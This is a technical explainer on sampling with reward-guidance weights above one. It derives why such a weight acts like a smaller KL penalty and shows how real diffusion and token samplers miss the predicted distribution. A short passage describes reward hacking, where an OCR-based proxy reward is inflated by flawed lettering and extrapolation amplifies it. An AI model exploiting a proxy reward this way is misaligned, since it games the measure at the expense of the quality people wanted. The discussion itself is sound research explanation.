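# Guidance weights above one: sampling beyond a fine-tuned model

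## Reference model, fine-tuned model and guidance weight

Guidance with a weight above one is a way to sample from a generative model that has been fine-tuned toward a reward. At each step, the sampler runs both the fine-tuned model and the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. It multiplies the difference between their outputs by the guidance weight, w, and adds the result to the reference model's output. Setting w = 0 gives the reference model, and w = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A weight above one moves the output further in the direction of fine-tuning than training did, without any more training.

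Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that turns written prompts into pictures, often drops or garbles letters when a prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, fine-tuned the model to render text correctly. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, then ran the original and tuned models together at a range of guidance weights, w. Text accuracy, on a scale where 1 means perfect spelling, was 0.543 at w = 0 (the original model) and 0.886 at w = 1 (the tuned model). At w = 2.2, the closest to 2 that they tested, it was 0.921, so the extra weight removed about three tenths of the errors that training had left. An automatic score for visual appeal, which runs from about 1 to 10, fell from 5.40 to 5.20 to 5.07 at the same three weights. Jin and colleagues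 treat this small decline as minor, but the score fell with every increase in weight they tried.

### The reward and the penalty

Every training prompt for the text model was "A sign that says" followed by the requested words in quotation marks. For each prompt, the model generated a group of images, and an optical character recognition (OCR) program read the text in each one. The reward was 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the OCR output into the requested text and n is the length of the requested text. For "Upgrades Available", which has 18 characters including the space, two wrong letters give 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. Training then raised the probability of images that scored above their group's average and lowered the probability of the rest.

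The reward measures how well an OCR program can read the sign, which is not quite the same as how well the sign is drawn. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined where the two differ. OCR programs rely on regularities of language, so they often read a word with a missing or spurious stroke as the intended word. They also tend to skip regions where their confidence is low, so blurred or distorted lettering may not count at all. Both failures make the measured edit distance too small and the reward too high. A score like this is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the quality people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. Rewards learned from human choices are proxies too, since a model trained on people's past comparisons can only predict what they would prefer.

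Nothing in the text reward looks after the rest of the picture. Fine-tuning therefore usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref the reference model and r(x) the reward for output x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term is the average, over outputs sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows large when π often produces outputs that π_ref would almost never produce. The coefficient β weights this penalty, so a smaller β lets π move further from π_ref. In flow-based image models, the penalty applies to each denoising step separately. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) gives the objective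 in that form and states that the penalty discourages reward hacking and limits the loss of abilities the model had before.

The text-rendering model shows what the penalty buys. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained it both ways, and text accuracy reached 0.93 without the KL penalty and 0.92 with it. They then gave both versions a varied set of general prompts and scored the images with ImageReward, a model of human preferences that judges fit to the prompt as well as visual quality. The original model scored 0.87, the version trained with the penalty 0.95, and the version trained without it 0.58. One extra point of spelling accuracy came with a large loss elsewhere. (Their accuracy for the original model is 0.59, against the 0.543 that Jin and colleagues report. The latter sampled in 20 steps and the former by default in 40, which may explain the gap, but in any case figures from the two papers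 do not mix.)

β is hard to choose. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model trained with too large a β stays so close to its reference that it learns little from the reward, while one trained with too small a β overfits the reward and loses coherence or drifts off topic. The standard remedy is to train several models with different values of β and compare them, which takes a lot of compute when the models are large. A guidance weight is attractive because it could replace this search with less compute. In theory, a weight of w has the same effect as a KL penalty w times smaller.

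### What the models output, and how to combine it

A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it outputs logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probability of each possible next token. The sampler draws a token, appends it, and feeds the longer text back into the model.

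Image generators of the kind above start from random noise and turn it into a picture over a series of denoising steps. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. The score points in the direction in which a small change to the current noisy image would raise its probability fastest. A flow-matching model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which the current noisy image should move along its path toward a finished picture. At a given time, the velocity is a fixed multiple of the score plus a fixed multiple of the noisy image. When velocities are mixed with coefficients that add up to one, the image term stays the same, so a rule for mixing scores with such coefficients also works for velocities.

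The rule is the same in all these cases:

$$\text{combined output} \;=\; \text{reference} \;+\; w\,(\text{fine-tuned} - \text{reference})$$

Both models receive the same input at each step, whether a partial text or a noisy image. The sampler combines their outputs, takes one step with the result, and passes the new state back to both. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, running the second model doubles decoding time and memory.

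Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B. The reference model gives them logits 2 and 1, so B has a probability of about 0.27. The fine-tuned model gives them logits 2 and 3, which raises B's probability to about 0.73. Extrapolating to w = 2 doubles the difference between the two models' logits, so the combined logits are 2 and 5, and B's probability is 0.95. The rule uses logits rather than probabilities because the same extrapolation on probabilities would give B a value of 1.19, which is above the maximum of 1.

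In *Flow-GRPO*, the KL penalty at each step is proportional to the squared distance between the fine-tuned velocity and the reference velocity. The guidance weight multiplies the distance itself. At w = 2, the combined velocity is twice as far from the reference as the fine-tuned velocity is, so its penalty for the same noisy image would be four times as large.

### Classifier-free guidance

The formula comes from classifier-free guidance (CFG), a method for making image generators follow a label or prompt more closely, and was only later used with rewards. An earlier method, classifier guidance, steered a diffusion model with the gradient of a separate image classifier. That classifier had to be trained on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one wouldn't work. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) attributes the search for a replacement partly to the burden of this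 training.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found that the generator could be guided without a separate classifier. They trained one network and hid the class label at random on some training examples, so that it learned to predict both with the label and without. Hiding the label 10 or 20 per cent of the time worked about equally well; 50 per cent was worse. At sampling time they amplified the difference between the two predictions by taking (1 + w) times the labelled prediction minus w times the unlabelled one. Their w is the guidance weight minus one, so their 0.3 is a guidance weight of 1.3 in the notation used above.

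They varied the weight from 1 to 5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured the results in two ways. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Inception score is higher when an image classifier can recognise the images with confidence. For images of 128 × 128 pixels, FID improved from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at a weight of 1.3, then worsened to 21.5 at a weight of 5. Inception score rose throughout, from 82 to 421. Individual images became cleaner and more typical of their class, but variety shrank, and at a weight of 4 the colours looked saturated. Users of image generators mostly accept this trade-off. Jin and colleagues report that the generally recommended prompt weights for the models they tested range from 4.5 to 7.5. Weights well above one were therefore already routine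 in image generation when researchers put a reward-tuned model into the formula.

Ho and Salimans also wanted to drop the classifier because following its gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a search for small changes that fool the classifier. Classifier-guided images might have scored well on classifier-based measures partly for that reason. Reward guidance brings back a version of this problem, since the difference between a reward-tuned model and its reference contains whatever raised the reward during training, including any exploitation of the OCR program's blind spots.

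### Two weights in the same image system

Image systems that use reward guidance normally also use prompt guidance, and the two weights are easy to confuse. Prompt guidance compares one model's outputs with and without the prompt, while reward guidance compares the outputs of two models that both receive the prompt. Jin and colleagues, who call their method Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG), kept the prompt weight at 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 while they varied the reward weight w. The differences between w = 0, 1 and 2.2 in the text-rendering case therefore come from reward guidance alone, though they might change at another prompt weight.

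The prompt and reward guidance weights multiply when both are used. If prompt guidance with a weight of 4.5 is applied to each model first, and reward guidance with a weight of 2.2 is applied to the results, each step takes four predictions (each model with and without the prompt). The fine-tuned model's prompted velocity then has a coefficient of 4.5 × 2.2 = 9.9, and the other three coefficients add up to −8.9. A reward weight that looks modest can therefore amplify an extrapolation that is already large.

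### Notation across papers

Liu, Guo and colleagues applied the formula to language models, calling the method decoding-time realignment (DeRa) and the weight λ. They tested values of λ as high as 10. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith and colleagues, 2026) later extended realignment to the denoising steps of diffusion models.

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) introduced model extrapolation (ExPO) for language models. ExPO combines parameters, the numbers stored inside the network, whereas RLG and DeRa combine outputs. It takes the change in parameters from before alignment training to after it and extends that change by a further fraction α, for a total multiplier of 1 + α. The result is a single model that needs no extra computation to run. But a network's outputs are not a linear function of its parameters, so extending the change in parameters by some factor does not generally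 extend the change in outputs by the same factor. A weight of 1.5 in ExPO therefore may not behave like a weight of 1.5 in DeRa. Liu, Guo and colleagues also tried combining parameters to save computation, and found that it worked but performed worse than combining logits.

| Method | Source | Multiplier on the difference | What the method combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLG | Jin and colleagues | w | scores or velocities of a reference and a fine-tuned image model |
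| DeRa | Liu, Guo and colleagues | λ | logits of a reference and a fine-tuned language model |
| ExPO | *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* | 1 + α | parameters of a reference and a fine-tuned language model |
| CFG | Ho and Salimans | 1 + w (their w) | predictions of one image model with and without a label or prompt |

A guidance weight above one can cause two separate problems. Outputs can lose fidelity, meaning they stop looking natural or coherent and leave the range that the reference model learned from data. Outputs can also look natural but score well for the wrong reason, because the larger weight amplifies whatever the proxy reward encouraged by mistake.

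## Why a weight of w divides the KL penalty by w

The best solution to fine-tuning with a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by an exponential function of the output's reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. The guidance formula raises that exponential factor to the power w. Dividing the penalty coefficient β by w changes the factor in the same way, so both give the same distribution if training reached the best solution.

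Suppose a model can answer a prompt with only three outputs, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely output has the lowest reward. β is 1.

### The best solution under a KL penalty

Fine-tuning maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues adapted to language models in 2019. For a fixed prompt, the distribution that maximises the objective is

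$$\pi_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing the KL divergence out as a sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

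$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}} = -\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\beta) + \beta\log Z$$

The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest only when π equals π_β, where its value is β log Z.

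In the example, the exponential factors for A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 2.15. Dividing by Z gives the probabilities of an ideally fine-tuned model: 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Its expected reward is 1.06, up from 0.50, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.30 nats (the unit of KL when using natural logarithms). The objective is 1.06 − 0.30, which is 0.77 when computed from the unrounded values. This equals the natural logarithm of Z.

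### Reading the reward off the two models

The same formula works backwards. Dividing by the reference probability, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = r(x) - \beta\log Z$$

where π_ft is the fine-tuned model. The left-hand side is the implicit reward. Anyone who has both models can compute it for a given text without access to the reward that training used. For A, B and C it is −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2 with 0.77 taken off each.

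The missing constant is the same for all outputs for a given prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between them. It differs between prompts, so implicit rewards for different prompts are not comparable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs with a label for the one people preferred. Its loss contains only the difference between the two outputs' implicit rewards, so the constant cancels and DPO needs no separate reward model. Jin and colleagues point out that DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the result also applies to DPO-tuned models.

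The equation holds only if training reached the optimum. If training stopped short or ended up somewhere else, the log ratio still defines an implicit reward for which the fine-tuned model is the exact optimum, but that reward isn't the one the developers chose.

### Combining the models

Applied to log probabilities, the guidance rule multiplies powers of the probabilities, and the optimum can go straight in:

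$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-w}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ft}}^{\,w} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-w}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\right)^{w} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{w r/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta/w)}$$

The exponents of π_ref add up to one, and the reward term is multiplied by w. The last expression is therefore the earlier optimum with β/w in place of β, which is the tilted distribution at weight w. For w above one, the sum over all outputs must also stay finite, which it does for any reward with a maximum, such as text accuracy.

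Liu, Guo and colleagues derived this for language models in 2024. They noted that the algebra also holds for weights above one, which correspond to a smaller penalty. Jin and colleagues extended the result to diffusion and flow models in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Their argument starts from the scores, which are gradients of log probabilities. The difference between the fine-tuned and reference scores, times β, is the gradient of the implicit reward. Guidance therefore moves each noisy image toward higher implicit reward, and w sets how strongly. They identify the target distribution from the last denoising steps, where the noisy image is almost the finished one.

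Other work on diffusion models reached the same rule with more caveats. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact push that a reward adds at each noise level, which depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all the finished images the current noisy image could become. Dividing β by w does not in general multiply this push by w, but it does under the paper's approximation, which replaces the average of the exponential with the exponential of the average. Manujith and colleagues proved their version of the rule for single denoising steps and weights between 0 and 1. They found that moderate weights above one still approximated a smaller penalty, but that sampling became unstable at higher weights.

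The derivation applies to the probabilities of whole outputs. Samplers combine the models one token or one denoising step at a time, so the result may not hold for them even when training was perfect.

### The same exponent by other routes

A developer could reach the target for w = 2 by training twice. The fine-tuned model from the first round becomes the new reference, and a second round with the same β multiplies its probabilities by exp(r/β) again, for a total factor of exp(2r/β). *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) proves more generally that, in its own training scheme, replacing the reference m times has the same effect as a penalty of β/(m + 1). Repeated training has an advantage over guidance because each round scores fresh outputs with the actual reward, while guidance relies on the log ratio from the original training.

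*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) trains a third model, using the log ratio between a tuned model and a reference model as the reward. It multiplies this reward by a factor that corresponds to 1/β. With a factor of 2, the third model's target is the distribution that guidance aims at with w = 2, but sampling requires running only the third model.

The effective weight also depends on the reference model. A user may have only an intermediate checkpoint that has already received part of the tuning. *DreOPD* (2026) shows that if this checkpoint already has a fraction ρ of the full tilt, using it as the reference with a weight of w gives an effective weight of 1 + (w − 1)(1 − ρ). With a half-tuned reference, a weight of 2 therefore acts like 1.5, because the difference between the two models contains only half of the change from training.

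### Three outputs at four weights

The tilted distributions for the example are as follows.

| w | Penalty β/w | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

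The guidance formula gives the same numbers without using the rewards. At w = 2, it squares the fine-tuned probability and divides the result by the reference probability. For C, that is 0.343² / 0.1, or 1.18. The values for A and B are 0.13 and 0.48, and dividing 1.18 by the sum of all three gives C a probability of 0.66.

Fine-tuning raised output B's probability from 0.30 to 0.38, but extrapolation lowers it, first to 0.27 and then to 0.05. As w increases, the logarithm of an output's probability changes at a rate of (r(x) − average reward)/β, so an output gains probability only while its reward is above the current average. B has a reward of 1, and the average passes 1 at a weight of about 0.9, so its probability falls beyond that point. A larger weight does "more of what fine-tuning did" to the log ratio between any two outputs, which grows in proportion to w, but not necessarily to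 the probability of a particular output.

As w grows, the probability of C approaches 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that, as β approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the reference model can produce. An output with zero reference probability stays at zero under any weight. In this example, the KL divergence rises toward the value it would have if C were certain, which is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. At a weight of 4, it is already most of the way there.

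### The price of extra reward

The rate of change that explains B's rise and fall also shows what extrapolation costs. Averaging it over outputs gives a general rule, which *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) sets out in an appendix: under an exponential tilt, the average of any quantity changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. In the notation used here, the average of f changes at a rate of Cov(f, r)/β per unit of w. When f is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, derive the matching formula for the KL divergence in a paper on fine-tuning control policies. Together these give

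$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w(r)}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{d}{dw}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_w\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{w\,\mathrm{Var}_w(r)}{\beta^2}$$

where π_w is the tilted distribution at weight w and the subscript w marks averages over it. Both rates are never negative, so a larger weight can't reduce the expected proxy reward in theory.

The gains shrink once most outputs score about the same. In the example, the variance of the reward is 0.62 at w = 1, 0.39 at w = 2 and 0.06 at w = 4. A slight increase in the weight therefore raises the average reward about a tenth as much at w = 4 as at w = 1. The text-rendering model's accuracy flattened similarly above w = 1.

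Dividing the second rate by the first cancels the variance and leaves w/β. At weight w, each further unit of expected reward therefore adds w/β nats of KL divergence. In the example, where β is 1, the increase is 1 nat per unit of reward at w = 1 and 4 nats at w = 4. The average increase per unit between two weights lies between the values at those weights. It is about 1.5 nats from w = 1 to w = 2 and about 2.7 from w = 2 to w = 4.

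No distribution with the same KL divergence as the tilted distribution at weight w has a higher expected reward. If one did, it would score higher on the objective with penalty β/w, which contradicts the proof that the tilted distribution maximizes that objective. Ideal guidance therefore achieves the highest expected reward possible at its KL divergence, and the weight only determines what that divergence is.

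The covariance rule also applies to side effects. Jin and colleagues observed that the average aesthetic score of generated signs falls as w rises. According to the theory, this happens because the more readable images sampled at those weights tend to be a little less attractive. It can happen even if the reward doesn't include attractiveness.

### Reward gain and the Jeffreys divergence

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact expression for the total gain in reward. It uses the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second plus the KL divergence from the second to the first. Written for guidance at weight w, their identity is

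$$\mathbb{E}_w[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r] = \frac{\beta}{w}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_w\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_w)\right]$$

The proof starts with the reward, which at weight w equals β/w times the log ratio of π_w to π_ref, plus a constant. Averaging the reward over outputs of π_w gives β/w times the usual KL divergence, plus the constant. Averaging it over outputs of π_ref gives −β/w times the reverse divergence, plus the same constant. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant.

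In the three-output example at w = 2, the usual divergence is 1.06 and the reverse one is 1.11. Half of their sum is 1.09, which matches the rise in expected reward from 0.50 to 1.59. At w = 4 the two divergences are 2.02 and 3.75, and a quarter of their sum is 1.44, which again equals the rise in expected reward.

In the example, the usual KL levels off at large weights while the reverse KL keeps growing. The usual KL averages over the guided model's outputs and can never exceed 2.30 nats. The reverse KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so it becomes large when guidance has almost eliminated outputs that used to be common. It has no upper bound here, and at high weights it grows by about 1.5 nats per unit of w because A, the reference model's most common output, keeps getting rarer. Someone who tracks only the usual KL would miss this continuing decline.

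Earlier work described the reward gain as roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their identity as a correction to that rule. The two agree for small departures from the reference, where the gain is proportional to w and the KL to w². The identity also holds exactly for large departures and for any distribution of rewards.

They also show how to predict the gain before any training, using only samples from the reference model and their rewards. Each sample gets a weight of exp(r/β), or exp(wr/β) for guidance, and the predicted gain is the difference between the weighted average reward and the plain average. Fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though small penalties needed more because a few high-reward samples then dominate the weighted average. When they used this method to draw the boundary for a summarisation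 task and a safety task, models trained with the common reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well below it, so the assumption that training reaches the optimum is a strong one.

### A test in one dimension

Jin and colleagues tested the β/w result on a flow-matching model that generates single numbers. The reference distribution was a mixture of two bell curves, 0.7 N(−2.5, 0.25) + 0.3 N(2.5, 0.49), so about 70 per cent of samples fell around −2.5 and the rest around 2.5. The reward was 0.1x, which favours larger numbers. They fine-tuned the model with β = 0.3 by policy gradient, a basic reinforcement learning method. They then plotted samples drawn at several guidance weights against the curves that theory predicts, and the two matched closely.

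At weight w, the tilt multiplies the density at x by exp(wx/3). The cluster centres are 5 apart, so each unit of w multiplies the odds of the right-hand cluster by about 5.4, slightly more than e^{5/3}. If 0.25 and 0.49 are variances, the right-hand cluster's predicted share of the probability is 30 per cent at w = 0, 70 per cent at w = 1 and 93 per cent at w = 2. The clusters also shift slightly, with the right-hand centre moving from 2.5 to 2.66 and then to 2.83. If 0.25 and 0.49 are standard deviations instead, the rounded percentages are the same.

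But a linear reward is an easy case. It moves the centre of a single bell curve without changing the width. Adding noise widens the reference and fine-tuned curves equally, so at every noise level their scores differ by a constant independent of x. Adding w times this constant to the reference score gives exactly the score of a curve shifted w times as far, which is the curve that a penalty of β/w produces. Guidance is therefore exact at every denoising step. In the mixture, the same reasoning applies within each cluster once the noise is low enough to tell the clusters apart. The sampler can then go wrong only in how it divides its samples between the two clusters, so the mixture is a much milder test than an image model with a learned or rule-based reward.

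The linear reward also has no maximum, so the distribution never settles on a best output as w grows, unlike in the three-output example. The right-hand cluster keeps moving by about 0.16 per unit of w. At w = 10 its centre would be at 4.13, more than two standard deviations from its centre under the reference model, and few of the reference model's samples lie that far out.

### The same reward at a smaller penalty

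Guidance with a weight above one gives the optimum for the same reward under a smaller KL penalty, which is an improvement only if the original penalty was too large. In the three-output example, the objective with β = 1 is 0.50 for the reference model and 0.77 for the fine-tuned model. It falls to 0.53 at w = 2 and to −0.08 at w = 4, which is worse than no fine-tuning. The objective falls because, above w = 1, each extra unit of reward adds more than one unit of penalty at the original β. With β = 0.5, however, the distribution at w = 2 scores higher than the fine-tuned model, 1.06 against 0.92.

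Under this theory, developers who chose β to match the drift they would accept have no reason to use a weight above one. The argument for a larger weight is that β is usually a guess.

The weight also does not correct errors in the reward. It widens the gap in implicit reward between two outputs without changing which is higher. If C scores 2 only because an OCR program fails to detect a missing stroke, sampling with a weight of 4 will still produce C 95 per cent of the time.

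## Why real samplers miss the predicted distribution

Samplers that combine two imperfect networks at each step do not reproduce the tilted distribution exactly, and the fine-tuned network may itself fall short of the optimum. Most of these errors grow as w rises.

### Adding noise and tilting in the wrong order

A diffusion sampler needs a score at every noise level. To draw from the tilted distribution exactly, it would need the scores of a distribution that was tilted first and then noised. The guidance formula instead tilts the two models' already noised distributions. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) uses a Gaussian example with an exact solution to show that the order matters. The paper covers prompt guidance, but the algebra is the same for any two models.

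Halving the variances in their example gives a reference model N(0, 1) and a fine-tuned model N(0, 1/2), both bell curves centred on zero. This fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward −x²/2 with β = 1. When bell curves are raised to powers and multiplied, the reciprocals of their variances add, weighted by the powers. The tilted distribution at weight w therefore has variance 1/(1 + w), which is 1/3 at w = 2.

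When noise with a variance of 1 is added, the result depends on the order of the steps. Tilting before adding noise gives a variance of 1/3 + 1, or 1.33. If the noise is added first, the two models have variances of 2 and 1.5, and the formula gives 1/(2/1.5 − 1/2), or 1.2. The combined score therefore pulls samples toward zero about 11 per cent too strongly at this noise level.

These errors accumulate over the run. At noise variance t, the two scores are −x/(1 + t) and −x/(½ + t), and a deterministic sampler follows

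$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x}{2}\left[\frac{w}{\tfrac12+t} + \frac{1-w}{1+t}\right]$$

as t falls to zero. The solution is that x² stays proportional to (½ + t)^w (1 + t)^{1−w}. A run that starts from very large noise ends with variance (1/2)^w, which is 1/4 at w = 2 instead of 1/3. A stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, ends with (1 − 2^{1−2w})/(2w − 1), or 7/24 at w = 2.

| w | Exact variance | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler | Exact weight with the deterministic sampler's variance |
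|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.125 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 15 |

The last column is 2^w − 1. A user who sets w = 4 and expects a penalty four times smaller gets the distribution for a penalty fifteen times smaller. Below one the error changes sign: at w = 0.5 the deterministic sampler's variance is 0.71, where the exact value is 0.67. (Bradley and Nakkiran's text puts the stochastic sampler's variance at about twice the exact one for large weights, but their own formulas give about half.)

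Jin and colleagues use a deterministic solver for RLG, so the deterministic column is the relevant one for their images, insofar as a bell curve resembles an image distribution. Their derivation relies on the last denoising steps, where the combined score is correct. But earlier steps have already squeezed the samples too close together, and the last steps don't spread them out again. Their one-dimensional test could not have shown this because its reward was linear.

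Bradley and Nakkiran also found that, in the limit of many small steps, the stochastic sampler alternates between an ordinary deterministic denoising step with the fine-tuned model and a step of Langevin dynamics, which nudges a sample along a score and adds a little random noise. Enough Langevin steps at one noise level would bring samples to the distribution with that score, which here is the noisy tilted distribution at weight 2w − 1. At w = 2, the Langevin step therefore moves samples toward a weight of 3, but one step per noise level is not enough to get there. In the Gaussian example, the result matches an exact weight of 2.4. At w = 4, the Langevin step moves samples toward a weight of 7, and the result matches 6.1.

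They have no such account of the deterministic sampler, although it is more common in practice. They also could not explain why the two samplers usually make similar images when the theory allows them to differ so much. In a test with three clusters, the two samplers became more alike when the clusters were wider and overlapped more, so the single bell curve may exaggerate the difference.

### Drift toward the edge

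In the Gaussian example, the samplers get the strength of the tilt wrong but keep the right shape. With more than one cluster, they can get the shape wrong too. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies guidance toward one of two groups of data that do not overlap. In terms of rewards, outputs in the target group pass and the rest fail, and the fine-tuned model produces only passing outputs. All passing outputs are equally good, so the tilted distribution is the same at every weight of one or more.

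The deterministic sampler nevertheless moves toward the passing outputs that lie farthest from the failing ones. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, at large weights, nearly all samples end up close to those outputs. Noise is again the cause, because at high noise levels the two groups overlap and the difference between the scores points away from the failing group. A larger weight pushes samples further in that direction. Moving a passing output farther from the failures does not raise its reward. Any pass-or-fail reward could produce the same drift, including the success labels used for some robot policies.

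Bradley and Nakkiran saw something similar with bell curves centred at −3 and 3. Both samplers overshot the cluster they were meant to reproduce, and the deterministic one also produced a lopsided distribution.

### The Feynman–Kac correction

Ordinary guidance can be corrected in principle. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, run many samples side by side with the usual stochastic sampler and attach a weight to each sample. The logarithm of that weight grows at the rate

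$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,w(w-1)\,\lVert s_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)-s_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\rVert^2$$

where s_ft and s_ref are the two models' scores and σ_t sets how much fresh noise the sampler adds. At intervals, the algorithm copies samples with high weights and discards samples with low ones. The Feynman–Kac formula, a result that connects weighted random paths to the equation for their density, guarantees that the reweighted samples follow the tilted noisy distribution at every step, and hence the right distribution at the end.

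In the Gaussian example, the two scores differ most for samples far from zero. Those samples gain weight, which offsets the excess pull toward the centre. The factor w(w − 1) is zero at w = 0 and w = 1, where guidance needs no correction. It is 2 at w = 2 and 12 at w = 4. Between 0 and 1 it is negative, which is consistent with guidance leaving the samples too spread out.

The guarantee assumes exact scores and a very large number of samples. When Skreta and colleagues applied the correction to prompt guidance in Stable Diffusion XL, a few samples took nearly all the weight, and each batch collapsed into near copies of one image. They either ran a batch of 64 to get one image or weakened the sample weights, which restores variety but gives up exactness. On eight prompts, the weakened version averaged an ImageReward of 1.13, compared with 0.87 for ordinary guidance. But it also used a prompt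 weight of 5.5 instead of 7.5 and far more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction.

Some rewards allow a more direct route. *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* (McDonald and Bartlett, 2026) considers data whose values are each −1 or 1 and a reward that is linear in those values, although few rewards of practical interest are linear. In this case, the denoiser for the tilted distribution is exactly the reference denoiser evaluated at a shifted and rescaled input, with nothing added to its output. Ordinary training does not cover such inputs, so McDonald and Bartlett had to change how they trained the reference network.

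### Choosing tokens one at a time

The mismatch also occurs without continuous noise. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) examines models that generate by filling in masked tokens. In its small example, the samples did not follow the tilted distribution at any weight above one.

For ordinary language models, which write from left to right, sampling from the exact tilted distribution over whole responses would require a sum over every possible response. DeRa therefore applies the formula separately to each next token, and Liu and colleagues did not expect the result to match a retrained model perfectly.

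Suppose β = 1 and a response can begin with token A or token B, which are equally likely under the reference model. Responses that begin with A always earn a reward of 1. Responses that begin with B earn 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, depending on the tokens that follow. For example, A could begin a cautious answer and B an ambitious one that usually fails.

The fine-tuned optimum multiplies A by e, or 2.72. It multiplies B by the average of the exponential factor over B's continuations, which is ¼e² + ¾, or 2.60. B's probability therefore falls from 50 to 49 per cent. At w = 3, the exact target multiplies A by e³, or 20.1, and B by ¼e⁶ + ¾, or 101.6, so B should begin about 83 per cent of responses.

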